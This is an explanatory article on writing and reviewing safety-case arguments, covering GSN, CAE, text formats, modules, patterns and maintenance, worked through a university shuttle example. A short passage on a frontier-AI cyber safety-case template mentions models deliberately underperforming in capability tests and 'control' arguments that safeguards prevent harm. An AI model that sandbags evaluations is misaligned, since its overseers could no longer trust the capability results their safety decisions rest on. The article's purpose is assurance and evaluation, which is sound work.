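Some words, such as "appropriate", "effective", "normal", "often" and "timely" on SCSC's list, need a definition in context before anyone can check the claim. "The detector responds appropriately in normal traffic" could be true of almost any detector. The author could define "appropriately" and "normal" in context, or write "The detector reports every pedestrian within 20 metres when fewer than 30 people are in view". The author should then check that the evidence supports "every", because SCSC also warns that words like "all" and "every" may claim too much.

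The list is not complete. In SCSC's own press example, several goals are claims that a hazard is "sufficiently mitigated", but no context element defines how much mitigation is sufficient.

A word can also change its meaning partway down an argument. If "software" means everything on the shuttle's computers in one goal and only the detector in the goals beneath it, nobody has argued that the operating system is safe. Writing "detector software" in the lower goals would make the gap obvious.

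Other claims are ambiguous. One example is the goal "The warning light flashes momentarily before the shuttle moves". SCSC points out that "momentarily" means "for a short time" in British English but can mean "in a moment" to an American. A better version is "The warning light flashes once, for half a second, before the shuttle moves".

Word order can also cause ambiguity, as in "The shuttle only brakes for pedestrians on the road". This could mean that the shuttle does not brake for cars, does not brake for people on the pavement, or brakes without sounding its horn. SCSC advises putting "only" next to the words it limits. If the author meant the second of these, the goal should read "The shuttle brakes for a pedestrian only if that person is on the road". A reviewer might then ask about someone who is about to step off the kerb.

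### What a correct diagram can hide

A GSN diagram makes it easy to see what each claim depends on. In the shuttle's diagram, a manager can see that four of the eight goals still have no support. A reviewer can see that G3 depends on an assumption about how often people cross, and can ask the university to count the crossings. Kelly reports that companies using GSN had better discussions and agreed on their arguments sooner, because everyone involved understood the argument better. But he helped develop the notation and gives no measurements.

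The diagram is less clear about how the elements combine. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Jessica Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe the meaning of GSN as still largely informal. They point out that readers have to judge whether a goal needs all of its subgoals or just one, how far context applies, and what to do about uncertain or conflicting evidence. SCSC does give rules for some of this, for example that context applies to everything beneath it. But suppose a goal has two test reports under it and the developer withdraws one. By drawing both, the author asserted that they were enough together, but the diagram does not show whether the remaining report is enough by itself.

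ASEMS warns that poorly applied GSN may give an unrealistic impression of rigour. The University of York quotes the Nimrod inquiry's description of GSN as a useful way to present a complex safety argument. But Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, also criticised consultants for producing charts that could be yards long and became an end in themselves.

SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. The shuttle's diagram follows the rules for shapes and arrows but still contains a serious error. To get from G4 and G5 to G3, the author multiplied the failure rates of the two braking systems. That works only if the radar is as reliable in the crossings where the detector fails as it is in all the others. It may be less reliable in those crossings because a small child crouching in the road, for example, may be hard for both the cameras and the radar to pick up.

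Suppose radar-triggered braking fails in 1 in 50 of the crossings where detector-triggered braking has already failed. G4 and G5 could both still be true, because those crossings are so rare that they hardly affect the radar's overall failure rate. But 250 detector failures would then lead to five serious injuries per 10 million kilometres, which is 20 times the limit in G3 and five times the limit for the whole shuttle.

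The author could have made this error easier to find by including the missing strategy, "Argument by multiplying the failure rates of the two braking systems". A reviewer would then probably ask whether the systems fail independently. To repair the argument, the author should change G5 to "Radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the crossings in which detector-triggered braking fails". The developer would also need new evidence, because the track tests in T2 used ordinary crossings, and the detector would have handled almost all of those.

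## What other ways of presenting an argument are there, and do readers understand them better?

The error in the shuttle's GSN diagram was hidden because GSN let the author place two claims under a third without saying why they were enough to support it. Some other formats require authors to write down the reason. One is claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), the main diagram-based alternative to GSN. Others present the argument as text. CAE's developers, like GSN's, drew on Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday arguments.

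### Toulmin's six parts

Toulmin thought that formal logic neglects much ordinary reasoning, in which people say "probably" or "this suggests that". In one of his examples, which Rushby quotes, hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic.

The table applies Toulmin's six parts to one step of the shuttle's argument. Suppose the track tests of the radar brake consisted of 5,000 crossings.

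| Part | Role | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings |
| Data | The facts that support it | The brake worked in all 5,000 track tests |
| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | A brake that never failed in so many tests will rarely fail in similar conditions |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | If the brake failed once in 1,000 crossings on average, the chance of 5,000 successes in a row would be under 1% |
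| Qualifier | How strongly the author asserts the claim | "Very probably" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the step fails | People on the ring road may be harder for the radar to pick up than the dummies on the track |

Toulmin described single steps of argument, which later writers chained so that the claim of one step becomes the data for the next. Safety engineers kept most of Toulmin's scheme, but Rushby found that they had dropped the qualifier. Rushby would restore it wherever a step is not deductive, so that readers know whether the author means "proves" or "suggests".

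In other respects Rushby regrets Toulmin's influence. In conventional logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter to cover fields such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby sees no need for that in engineering, where the doubts concern facts about the world. The rebuttal in the shuttle example is such a doubt. An engineer can turn it into a claim, that people on the ring road are no harder to detect than the dummies, and then look for evidence.

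### Claims, arguments, evidence

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* presents CAE as a simple way to structure a safety case. A CAE diagram looks much like a GSN diagram, except that its arrows run upward, from the support to the claim. The more important difference is that CAE puts an argument node between a claim and its support to explain why the support is enough, while GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its subgoals. The explanation can be long, so a CAE reader has to rely more on the words and less on the layout.

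An author could write almost anything in an empty argument node. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard steps, or building blocks. Each block usually has its own side claim.

| Block | What the author does | Shuttle example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes "fewer than one serious injury per 10 million km" | The university accepts this rate as the meaning of "acceptably safe" |
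| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | One injury limit for each of the four groups of people | The groups include everyone, and the four limits add up to no more than the overall limit |
| Substitution | Transfers a claim between two things that are equivalent for the purpose | The radar brake works on Model C because it works on Model B | The two models have the same brakes, radar and weight |
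| Calculation | Works out a claim from other claims | The injury rate follows from the number of crossings and the failure rates of the two braking systems | The two systems fail independently |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to an item of evidence | The brake worked in all 5,000 track tests, according to report T2 | The instruments would have recorded any failure |

Decomposition needs particular care because some properties carry over from the parts to the whole and others don't. As Rushby points out, an author might argue that a program never crashes because none of its components does, but an aircraft isn't safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Sometimes the claims about the parts must differ from the claim about the whole. For example, a system will respond within 10 milliseconds if its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and the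 connections between them add at most 1 millisecond.

Substitution is common in medicine. American manufacturers use it when they argue that a device should be cleared because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

Logically, a side claim is just one more premise. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept that an author could draw it as an ordinary subclaim. They keep it separate because side claims are often the main source of remaining doubt. (They have also added a sixth block, for arguing that a claim is false.)

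An example in Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto for Assurance 2.0 shows the effect. They support the claim that a test process is sound with three subclaims: the testers can reliably judge whether each test passed, the procedure is sound, and the testers used the real software. Many readers would accept this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby then add a side claim that the testing could be undermined only if one of these subclaims were false. The side claim needs its own evidence, something like a hazard analysis of the test process, and a reader can now ask whether, for instance, somebody might have left failed tests out of the report.

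### From a measurement to its meaning

In Assurance 2.0, a safety case author adds evidence to the argument in two steps. The author first uses evidence incorporation to reach what *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) calls the "measured claim", which is about what the evidence is. The author then uses substitution to reach the "useful claim", which is about what the evidence means.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with software tests. The measured claim is that the tests exercised the program's code to a specified extent. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as a disabled debugging routine. Unreachable code is a hazard because a fault might cause it to run. The side claim might be that the testers measured coverage on the code the computer executes, not on the source code.

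For the shuttle's radar brake, the measured claim is that it worked in all 5,000 track tests, and the useful claim is that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings in service. Few people who had read the report would dispute the measured claim. Most of the doubt is about whether the track results predict how the brake will perform on the road.

Here is the branch about people crossing ahead, converted to CAE and written as text. Claims 3, 4 and 5 correspond to goals G3, G4 and G5 in the GSN version.

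```
Claim 3  The shuttle will seriously injure fewer than 0.25 people
         crossing ahead per 10 million km

   Argument (calculation): Fewer than 2.5 million crossings,
      multiplied by the two failure rates, leaves fewer than
      0.25 collisions. Each counts as a serious injury.
   Side claim: Radar-triggered braking is no more likely to fail
      when detector-triggered braking has failed

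[no support yet]

   Assumption  There is less than one crossing every 4 km

   Claim 4  Detector-triggered braking fails in fewer than
            1 in 10,000 crossings              [support omitted]

   Claim 5  Radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than
            1 in 1,000 crossings

      Argument (substitution): If the brake failed more often than
         this, 5,000 tests without a failure would be very unlikely.
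      Side claim: The track tests were at least as hard for the
         radar as crossings on the ring road    [no support yet]

      Claim 5.1  Radar-triggered braking worked in all 5,000
                 track tests

         Argument (evidence incorporation): The report gives the
            result of every test.
         Side claim: The instruments would have recorded any failure

[no support yet]
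         Evidence: Track test report T2, section 5
```

In the GSN version, the author put G4 and G5 directly under G3 and never said that the two braking systems had to fail independently. In this version, the author has to justify the multiplication, and the developer can see that nobody has tested the radar in the crossings that the detector misses. In the GSN version, the author also put report T2 directly under G5, which hid the move from the track to the ring road.

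A GSN author could have written all three side claims as goals, as was already done in G2 for the four groups. The advantage of CAE blocks is that they prompt the author to do so every time, though the answer may not be useful and the argument gets longer. This branch had six elements in GSN and has twelve here, even without the support for Claim 4. That adds a lot of reading in a large safety case, so it would be reasonable to use the blocks in full only for steps where a mistake could hurt somebody.

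### Arguments as text

Some people find diagrams hard to work with, as did Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA. In his 2008 paper *Safety Case Notations*, he rewrote a small GSN argument, about a control system with three hazards, in five text formats.

The first is ordinary prose, which lawyers and philosophers have always used for complicated arguments. The second, structured prose, keeps full sentences but labels the important parts, as in "The *evidence* for this *claim* is section 5 of track test report T2". Holloway's outline has short, numbered and indented lines, much like the text version of the shuttle's GSN argument. Another version uses the nested brackets of the programming language LISP and replaces each statement with a short name, which probably suits software better than human readers.

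The remaining format resembles a school geometry proof, with statements in one column and reasons in the other. Holloway wrote "establish" instead of "prove", because safety arguments are rarely deductive. The shuttle's branch would look like this:

| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. There are fewer than 2.5 million crossings in 10 million km | Assumption: less than one crossing every 4 km |
| 2. Detector-triggered braking fails in fewer than 250 of them | Line 1; road test report T1, section 3 |
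| 3. Radar-triggered braking fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases | Track test report T2, section 5 |
| 4. There are fewer than 0.25 collisions | Lines 2 and 3 |

The argument fails at line 3 because report T2, cited as evidence there, covers ordinary crossings, not the ones that the detector misses. A less careful author might have written "of all crossings" in line 3, which would move the error to line 4, where it is harder to see.

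Holloway's examples contain two mistakes that show how the formats differ. In the two-column version, the conclusion that all three hazards are under control cites the lines for the second and third hazards but not the first. A reader can find this omission by checking a few numbers. In the prose version, Holloway wrote in one place that all identified hazards had been "identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the first word should be "eliminated". The error is easy to miss because the sentence reads smoothly.

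*I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) lists other weaknesses of prose: ambiguity, poor structure, cross-references that interrupt the reader, and the difficulty of finding anything in a large case. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) say the worst problem is that readers may come away with different ideas of what the argument is. They include originators of GSN, so they are not neutral, but the problem will be familiar to anyone who has tried to summarise a long report. Good writing can overcome it, and the clearest safety case that Holloway and some colleagues had come across in earlier work was in prose.

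Holloway later developed a text notation for safety arguments. *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* describes the original version, which has a place for counter-arguments and stays closer to traditional ideas about argument. Holloway's 2023 revision lets authors mark an argument as deductive or not, and no longer requires them to always state their reasoning. Leaving out obvious reasoning saves time, but authors can be wrong about what is obvious, as the shuttle's author presumably was when multiplying two failure rates.

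In 2008, Holloway expected the safety community eventually to adopt text as its main format and keep diagrams as an aid. Researchers have not done so. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reviews 51 studies of security cases, of which 27 suggest GSN, nine CAE and six text. The evidence on industry is mixed. *I came, I saw, I certified* describes free text as the typical choice in industry, but of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had used narrative. The interviewers recruited them through their own professional networks, so the sample may over-represent enthusiasts.

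The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel is a common data format for software tools, not another format for readers. It is published by the Object Management Group, a computing standards body. Wei and colleagues explain that each tool had its own definition of GSN, so a diagram made in one might not open properly in another. The metamodel covers the elements of both GSN and CAE, and lets authors define a shared vocabulary and link claims to the underlying evidence.

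### What experiments have found

There is little direct evidence on which format readers understand best. Holloway wrote in 2008 that apparently nobody had run an adequate experiment, and that one would be very hard to design. One difficulty is deciding what counts as success. If readers of a diagram accept more arguments than readers of prose, the diagram may have helped them follow sound arguments, or it may have made them more likely to accept unsound ones.

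*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation influences the structure of the argument. This is relevant to people who write safety cases, but it doesn't show whether readers can follow the resulting argument or find its faults.

Rushby describes an experiment in which Adelman and colleagues tested Toulmin's scheme by asking people to judge the soundness of arguments in two invented magazine articles. The results were inconclusive, and the experimenters advised caution about the value of software based on the scheme. Rushby doubts that the experiment has much bearing on safety cases, which seems right because a magazine reader doesn't have to trace a claim through several layers of argument to a test report.

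Many of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed liked structured notations. One had faced hundreds of pages of safety documents that were hard to navigate, and found that the assurance case connected each piece of evidence to an argument. Four were critical, including one who complained that an argument consists of premises and reasoning, and that notations add unnecessary things such as context and solutions. These are informed opinions, but the interviewers didn't test anyone's understanding.

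The nearest measurements come from computer security, where analysts also choose between diagrams and text. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that in experiments, master's students understood security risks better from tables than from a diagram made of icons. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, gave two groups the same kind of diagram of possible attacks, with the risks marked as text for one group and graphically for the other. Both groups understood the material equally well, but the group with graphical markings spent 23% less time on each task.

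Neither result transfers easily to safety cases. The boxes in GSN and CAE contain whole sentences, so they may not share the faults of an icon diagram. In the second experiment, both groups read diagrams that differed only in their markings. The tasks also tested understanding of a model of risks, whereas an assessor has to judge whether an argument is good. A more informative experiment would give assessors the shuttle's faulty branch in GSN, CAE or two columns, and count how many in each group object to the multiplication.

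The format may matter less than its advocates suppose. Hawkins argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that practice can improve substantially without new notations or tools. The shuttle error partly supports this view, since an alert author could have avoided it in any of these formats.

### Choosing a format

Until someone runs better experiments, it makes sense to choose a format based on what the reader has to do. GSN seems a good choice for a team that is still working out the argument, because they can see the whole structure at once, notice which goals have no support and move parts around without rewriting pages of text.

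An assessor has to judge each step, so they need the reasons next to the claims. CAE with side claims is probably better for this, or the two-column format if the assessor dislikes diagrams. The developer could use GSN for most of the shuttle's argument and set out only the branch about crossings in full, because a wrong step there would do the most harm.

The university's managers will probably read the case once, from beginning to end, before deciding whether to let the shuttle run. A few pages of structured prose would suit them better, with the same claim numbers as the diagram so that they can ask the assessor about a particular claim. For the shuttle's operators, a table could list each operating limit beside the claim that depends on it, so that anyone considering running the shuttle after dark can see which claim would lose its support.

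All these versions should come from a single master copy. If people edit them separately, the assessor may approve one argument while the university relies on another. When Rushby reviewed Adelard's software in 2015, it could already display an argument in GSN or CAE and export it as a Word document.

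## How are large arguments divided, reused and kept up to date?

One branch of the argument for the shuttle, a fairly simple vehicle, took twelve elements in CAE. A typical safety case for a medium-sized North Sea oil platform is 490 to 660 pages long (Denney and Whiteside, 2012, *Hierarchical Safety Cases*). Authors therefore split large arguments into parts that different people can write, and borrow from arguments that have worked before.

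### Modules and contracts

A module is a part of an argument that its author keeps separate from the rest. For example, the shuttle's developer could write a module about the vehicle while the supplier of the radar brake writes another. The supplier may not want to show the developer its whole argument, because it contains trade secrets.

In GSN, the supplier marks some of its claims as public goals, which other modules may use. The module's interface lists these goals and any goals that need support from elsewhere. SCSC lets the supplier keep the rest of the module private, but each public goal must come with all the context and assumptions that apply to it, so that the developer can tell where the claim holds.

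To use another module's public goal, the developer draws an "away goal", a box that repeats the claim word for word and names the module it comes from. By doing so, the developer asserts that the claim supports the argument and that the contexts of the two modules agree. A developer who has not yet chosen a supplier can mark a goal as "to be supported by contract". The contract is a table or a short argument that records which goals in one module support which goals in another. If the developer changes supplier, they can rewrite the contract without changing their own module.

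SCSC describes four checks on a contract. Suppose the shuttle's module needs support for the claim that a remote attendant answers every emergency call within 30 seconds. A security company runs the control room, and its module has the public goal that its staff answer every call within 20 seconds.

In goal matching, the developer compares the two claims. Twenty seconds is stricter than thirty, so they match.

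The developer then checks that the contexts are consistent. In SCSC's example, a claim must hold seven days a week, but the argument supporting it covers only Monday to Friday. The contract here has the same flaw if the control room is staffed only on weekdays. It is then invalid however good the weekday evidence is, and comparing the wording of the two claims would not reveal the problem.

The cross-reference check confirms that every element one module cites exists in the other module's interface. If the security company has renumbered its goals, a reference may point to a goal number that no longer exists. Software can find such errors easily.

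Finally, the developer asks whether the support is sufficient. The staff can answer only the calls that reach them, so the developer also needs a claim about the phone link, perhaps from the network operator.

The company could repair the contract by staffing the control room at weekends and supplying evidence that it does. Alternatively, the developer could run the shuttle only on weekdays and change the top claim to match.

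SCSC considers recording context perhaps the most critical part of using modules well. Some mismatches in context are hard to spot, such as a test computer with a faster processor than the one in the vehicle. Circular arguments are also hard to spot, because each author may see only part of the circle. SCSC's "architecture view" helps by showing just the modules and the arrows between them. But two modules may legitimately support each other in different branches, so a reviewer who sees arrows in both directions still has to look inside the modules.

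### Views that hide detail

Denney and Whiteside leave the argument in one piece but let readers collapse parts of it. They added this feature to AdvoCATE, a safety case editor developed at NASA, and tried it on the safety case for the Swift unmanned aircraft. Software had generated part of that case from a proof about the autopilot's code, in so much detail that people couldn't read it.

The writer of a safety case can draw a box around a group of elements, which the reader can open or close to a single element. A closed box around a complete branch looks like an item of evidence, while one around a chain of reasoning that leads to further goals looks like a strategy. Groups of goals can also be boxed. Boxes may be nested but may not overlap, and opening them all restores the original argument.

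An author can't disguise a gap as evidence, because every path inside an evidence box must end in evidence. But a closed box hides the context and assumptions inside it. If the developer closed the branch under G3, the university would no longer see the assumption that there is less than one crossing every 4 km, even though the university is well placed to check it. An assessor should therefore review the argument with every box open.

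### Patterns and templates

A pattern is an argument with the particulars removed. It has placeholders, usually in curly brackets, which the next author replaces with details of a new system. The shuttle's argument could become this pattern:

```
Goal  {System} will seriously injure fewer than {limit} people
      per 10 million km

   Strategy  Argument over {n} groups of people

      Goal  The {n} groups include everyone {system} could
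            seriously injure

      Repeat for each group:
      Goal  {System} will seriously injure fewer than {limit / n}
            people in {group} per 10 million km

         Choose at least 1 of 2:
         Goal  {System} cannot reach {group} while moving
         Goal  {System} brakes reliably enough for {group}
```

The repeated part is an example of multiplicity, which a GSN diagram shows as a solid ball on the arrow. A solid diamond marks a choice, and a hollow ball marks an optional part. The shuttle's first argument left out the passengers, so the pattern includes a goal about completeness that later authors must support.

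SCSC asks pattern authors to state when a pattern applies, what it assumes and what work remains after someone has filled it in. It calls a pattern a "template" if it needs no further development and comes with a table of values. Its example table lists two hazards for an aircraft's fuel control software, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion, and how the software could contribute to each. The same argument applies to every row, which avoids pages of nearly identical diagrams. But a reader may not know whether a blank cell means "not applicable" or was left empty by mistake.

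Other authors use the word "template" more loosely. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for autonomous systems with machine learning, describe two extremes. At one extreme, a template is like a legal form for a will, where the user only fills in details. At the other, it covers the routine work and leaves the difficult thinking to the user. Bloomfield and colleagues aim for scaffolding that helps users develop their own understanding, which seems right for a technology that engineers are still learning to assure.

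### AMLAS: patterns for machine-learning components

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) combines argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence used in them. The process has six stages, each with its own pattern. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a stop-sign detector.

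| Stage | Main claim in the pattern | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | It detects a stop sign on the route in 95% of video frames within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | The model meets those requirements, restated in terms suited to machine learning | Its "mean average precision" is at least 0.90 in stated ranges of rain, fog and glare |
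| 3. Data | The data are sufficient | The developer removes images of German signs that British roads don't have |
| 4. Learning | The way the developer built the model is sufficient | A log explains why the developer chose an existing type of detector |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data not used to develop it | The tests include partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
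| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the system's requirements after installation | The developer tests the detector as part of the vehicle |

The scoping argument divides into development and deployment, and the development branch starts with the requirements pattern. The verification pattern then supports each requirement, while the data and learning patterns give reasons to trust the model.

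The argument could most easily go wrong at Stage 2. Mean average precision is a single score that reflects missed signs, false alarms and misplaced detections. A detector that placed every detection perfectly and never raised a false alarm, but missed the sign in 8% of frames, would score about 0.92 and pass, even though the system requires detection in 95% of frames. The number is only an illustration, and Paterson and colleagues say that the developer must show that the chosen threshold satisfies the original requirements. The pattern has a goal for this, but an author could still support it badly.

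In stage 3, the developer checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is hard to achieve even for simple tasks. Hawkins and colleagues consider 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, or 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The developer would then have to collect one or explain why the gap doesn't matter.

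Following AMLAS produces a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, counts 34 required items of safety evidence.

### A template for frontier AI

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn a defined task from labelled examples before they enter service, but large language models can do many tasks that nobody listed in advance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers one danger of these models, that they might help people carry out cyberattacks. Earlier papers had sketched parts of such cases, but none that Goemans and colleagues discuss gave a detailed template for a full argument.

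They make an inability argument, which claims that a model can't provide dangerous help even without safeguards. The argument uses CAE and first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. It covers the familiar kinds with "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.

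Nobody can test that directly, so the author chooses proxy tasks, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The author sets the pass mark by measuring how well people with different levels of skill do on these tasks. The lowest-level claims give the model's scores.

The argument also needs side claims, including that the exercises predict success in real attacks and that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. The second claim would be false if the evaluators gave up too early or the model deliberately did badly. The template also records reasons for doubt, including the developer's commercial interest in choosing tasks the model is bad at.

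Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That inference is probably the most questionable step in the argument. Unlike people, who usually learn easy skills before hard ones, a model might fail a beginner's exercise and still help an expert with one difficult part of an attack.

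The template was a proof of concept. Developers, including Google DeepMind, have since written safety cases for particular models. The strongest models are now so good at finding software flaws that their developers could hardly argue that the models are unable to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues mention two alternatives: a "control" argument, that safeguards prevent the harm, and a "trustworthiness" argument, that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't.

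### The risk of reuse

Reusing an argument saves work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that it can be dangerous if the argument doesn't suit the new system. An argument can become unsuitable quickly. For example, the 2024 cyber template says it is very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform in tests. A developer who fills in the template today has to test that judgement again.

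An author may also copy an example along with the pattern. The AMLAS guidance gives a sample requirement that a component identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If the shuttle's developer copied this figure, the pattern would look complete, but G4 requires detector-triggered braking to fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crossings. The two figures are compatible only if the detector gets several chances to see each person and rarely misses the same person every time. That may not hold for a child in a dark coat, who could be hard to see in every frame.

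SCSC requires authors to replace every placeholder before they deliver the argument, unless they supply a complete table of values with it. Software can fill in some patterns automatically. A leftover "{group}" is easy to find, but a vague replacement such as "all relevant conditions" is harder to notice and no more specific than the placeholder.

### Following the effects of a change

A safety case starts to go out of date as soon as the system enters service. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid describe how to use the links in a GSN diagram to update the case. An engineer identifies which element a change challenges, then follows the links to see what else the change might damage. If it challenges an item of evidence, the engineer looks at every claim that rests on that evidence, then at the claims above those. If it challenges a context element, the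 engineer must also look at everything beneath the claim that the context applies to.

These rules are designed to flag too many claims. The engineer decides which flagged claims the change really affects, and should record the reason for dismissing any of them. The engineer then chooses a repair and works back down from the highest damaged claim. Since a repair can cause damage elsewhere, the process may take several rounds.

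Kelly and McDermid's example is a nuclear reactor shutdown system that must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. Engineers later find a fault in the analysis tool. The tests still support the 5-second claim with plenty of margin, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, but the best option is probably to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they need to restate the 2.7-second claim but not the 5-second claim it supports.

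Suppose the shuttle's developer has already corrected G5, so that it concerns how often radar-triggered braking fails when detector-triggered braking has failed. The developer then retrains the pedestrian detector and calls the new software release 3.3.

| Goal | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|
| G1, the top claim | It names release 3.2, so it says nothing about the new software |
| G2, the groups include everyone | Probably none, but the engineer should record why |
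| G3, people crossing ahead | It loses support because it rests on G4 and G5 |
| G4, detector-triggered braking | It loses support because road test report T1 covers release 3.2 |
| G5, radar-triggered braking when the detector fails | It loses support because the new detector may fail in different crossings |
| G6 and G7, people behind parked cars and at stops | They have no support to lose yet, but future tests must use release 3.3 |
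| G8, passengers | It has no support yet, but more false alarms would mean more sudden braking and more falls |

G5 is easy to miss because nobody has changed the radar. An engineer who started from report T1 would go up through G4 and G3 to G1, and might never look at G5. Starting from the release number in G1 is safer because the engineer would then review everything below G1.

If new tests show only that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 8,000 crossings, G4 is no longer justified. The detector could then fail up to 313 times in 10 million kilometres. With a radar failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that would mean about 0.31 collisions, which exceeds G3's limit of 0.25. But if the evidence for G5 supports a radar failure rate below 1 in 2,000, the number of collisions stays below 0.16 and G3 still holds. Kelly and McDermid compare this kind of margin to a car's crumple zone and also recommend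 independent lines of evidence.

GSN doesn't show every dependency between items of evidence, so an engineer may need a separate record of which analyses use the results of others. If each module cites exact versions of the others, one change can force everybody to reissue their documents. SCSC suggests keeping a single index that lists which versions belong together.

### Updating the case from live data

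Some changes happen without anybody deciding to make them. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety argument depends on the assumption that drivers respond to the buzzer, but a driver who hears it too often may learn to cancel it without thinking. That assumption is then false, even though the train has not changed.

A dynamic safety case links claims to operating data so that engineers notice such changes. The shuttle could count crossings to check the assumption under G3. It could also record each time the radar triggers the brake but the detector doesn't. Every night, software could compare these counts with the claims and alert an engineer if a claim looks doubtful. The engineer would still have to decide what the alert means, since the radar may have reacted to a plastic bag rather than a person.

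Live data can reveal a false claim much faster than they can confirm a true one. If the shuttle drives 200 km a day, it will meet fewer than 50 crossings a day, or fewer than 9,200 between 1 March and 31 August. If the total were 9,200 and detector-triggered braking failed in 1 in 1,000 crossings, ten times the limit in G4, the developer could expect about nine failures and could act after the first few. Six months without a failure would not establish G4, because there would be a 40% chance of that result even if braking failed in exactly 1 in 10,000 crossings.

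The updating process needs its own argument. Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for it, with claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developer implements and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate.

The cyber template depends on live monitoring for new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. Goemans and colleagues ask the developer for evidence of adequate monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could spread before the developer reacts, and that the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer can't effectively withdraw a model it has released for anyone to download. The university could stop the shuttle with a phone call, but the safety case should state who may make that call and how many failures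 require it.

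## Which errors should a reviewer look for, and in what order?

Someone should review a safety case before anyone relies on it, and again after any large change. SCSC divides the review into five stages, adapted from a method Tim Kelly published in 2007. The reviewer first makes sure they understand the argument, then checks its structure, and then checks whether the author has explained it fully, before criticising the reasoning and auditing the evidence.

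The early stages are easier, and the later ones depend on them. A reviewer needs to know much more about shuttles to notice a missing hazard than to see an unconnected element in a diagram. A reviewer who begins with the reasoning may spend a day attacking a step that is sound but badly explained. SCSC therefore advises stopping the review when a problem at one stage is likely to cause more problems later. For example, if parts of the argument don't connect to the top claim, there is little point in checking whether they are explained well.

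It makes sense for a reviewer to send a case back once they have to guess what the argument is, because any further criticism would apply only to the guess. One misplaced box is not a reason to stop. In the doctoral thesis *Assurance Case Templates*, Chowdhury (2021) supports reviewers who refuse to evaluate a case because its structure, notation or appearance makes it impossible to understand.

Sending a case back is less disruptive early in a project, so SCSC recommends reviews throughout, if possible with the people who will accept or reject the case. They will rarely approve an unfinished argument, but they can say whether they see a serious flaw in it so far. If they aren't available, the developer can ask colleagues who haven't worked on the case to imagine having to accept it, since SCSC finds that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince.

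### Finding the argument

In the first stage, comprehension, the reviewer identifies the main claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. When the author has buried the argument in text, SCSC compares this task to "industrial archaeology" and notes that it can lead to rounds of comments about presentation with no discussion of the content. With a GSN diagram, the reviewer mostly has to check that each box contains the right kind of statement.

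The reviewer can start by checking that the top goal doesn't skip ahead to a particular safety measure, as SCSC's example "Interlocks fitted to machinery" does. (An interlock stops a machine when someone opens a guard.) If that is the top goal, nobody has to argue that interlocks are a good way to reduce the risk.

Authors also wrongly put evidence and assumptions in context boxes. In one of SCSC's examples, a goal claims that a system fails less than once in a million years, and a context box refers to the system's fault tree. The fault tree is evidence for the failure rate, so it belongs in a solution. In another, the context box contains an assumption that the system has no common-mode failures (single causes that disable several parts in the same way). These mistakes matter because context needs no support in GSN, so a reader may accept a doubtful statement as background.

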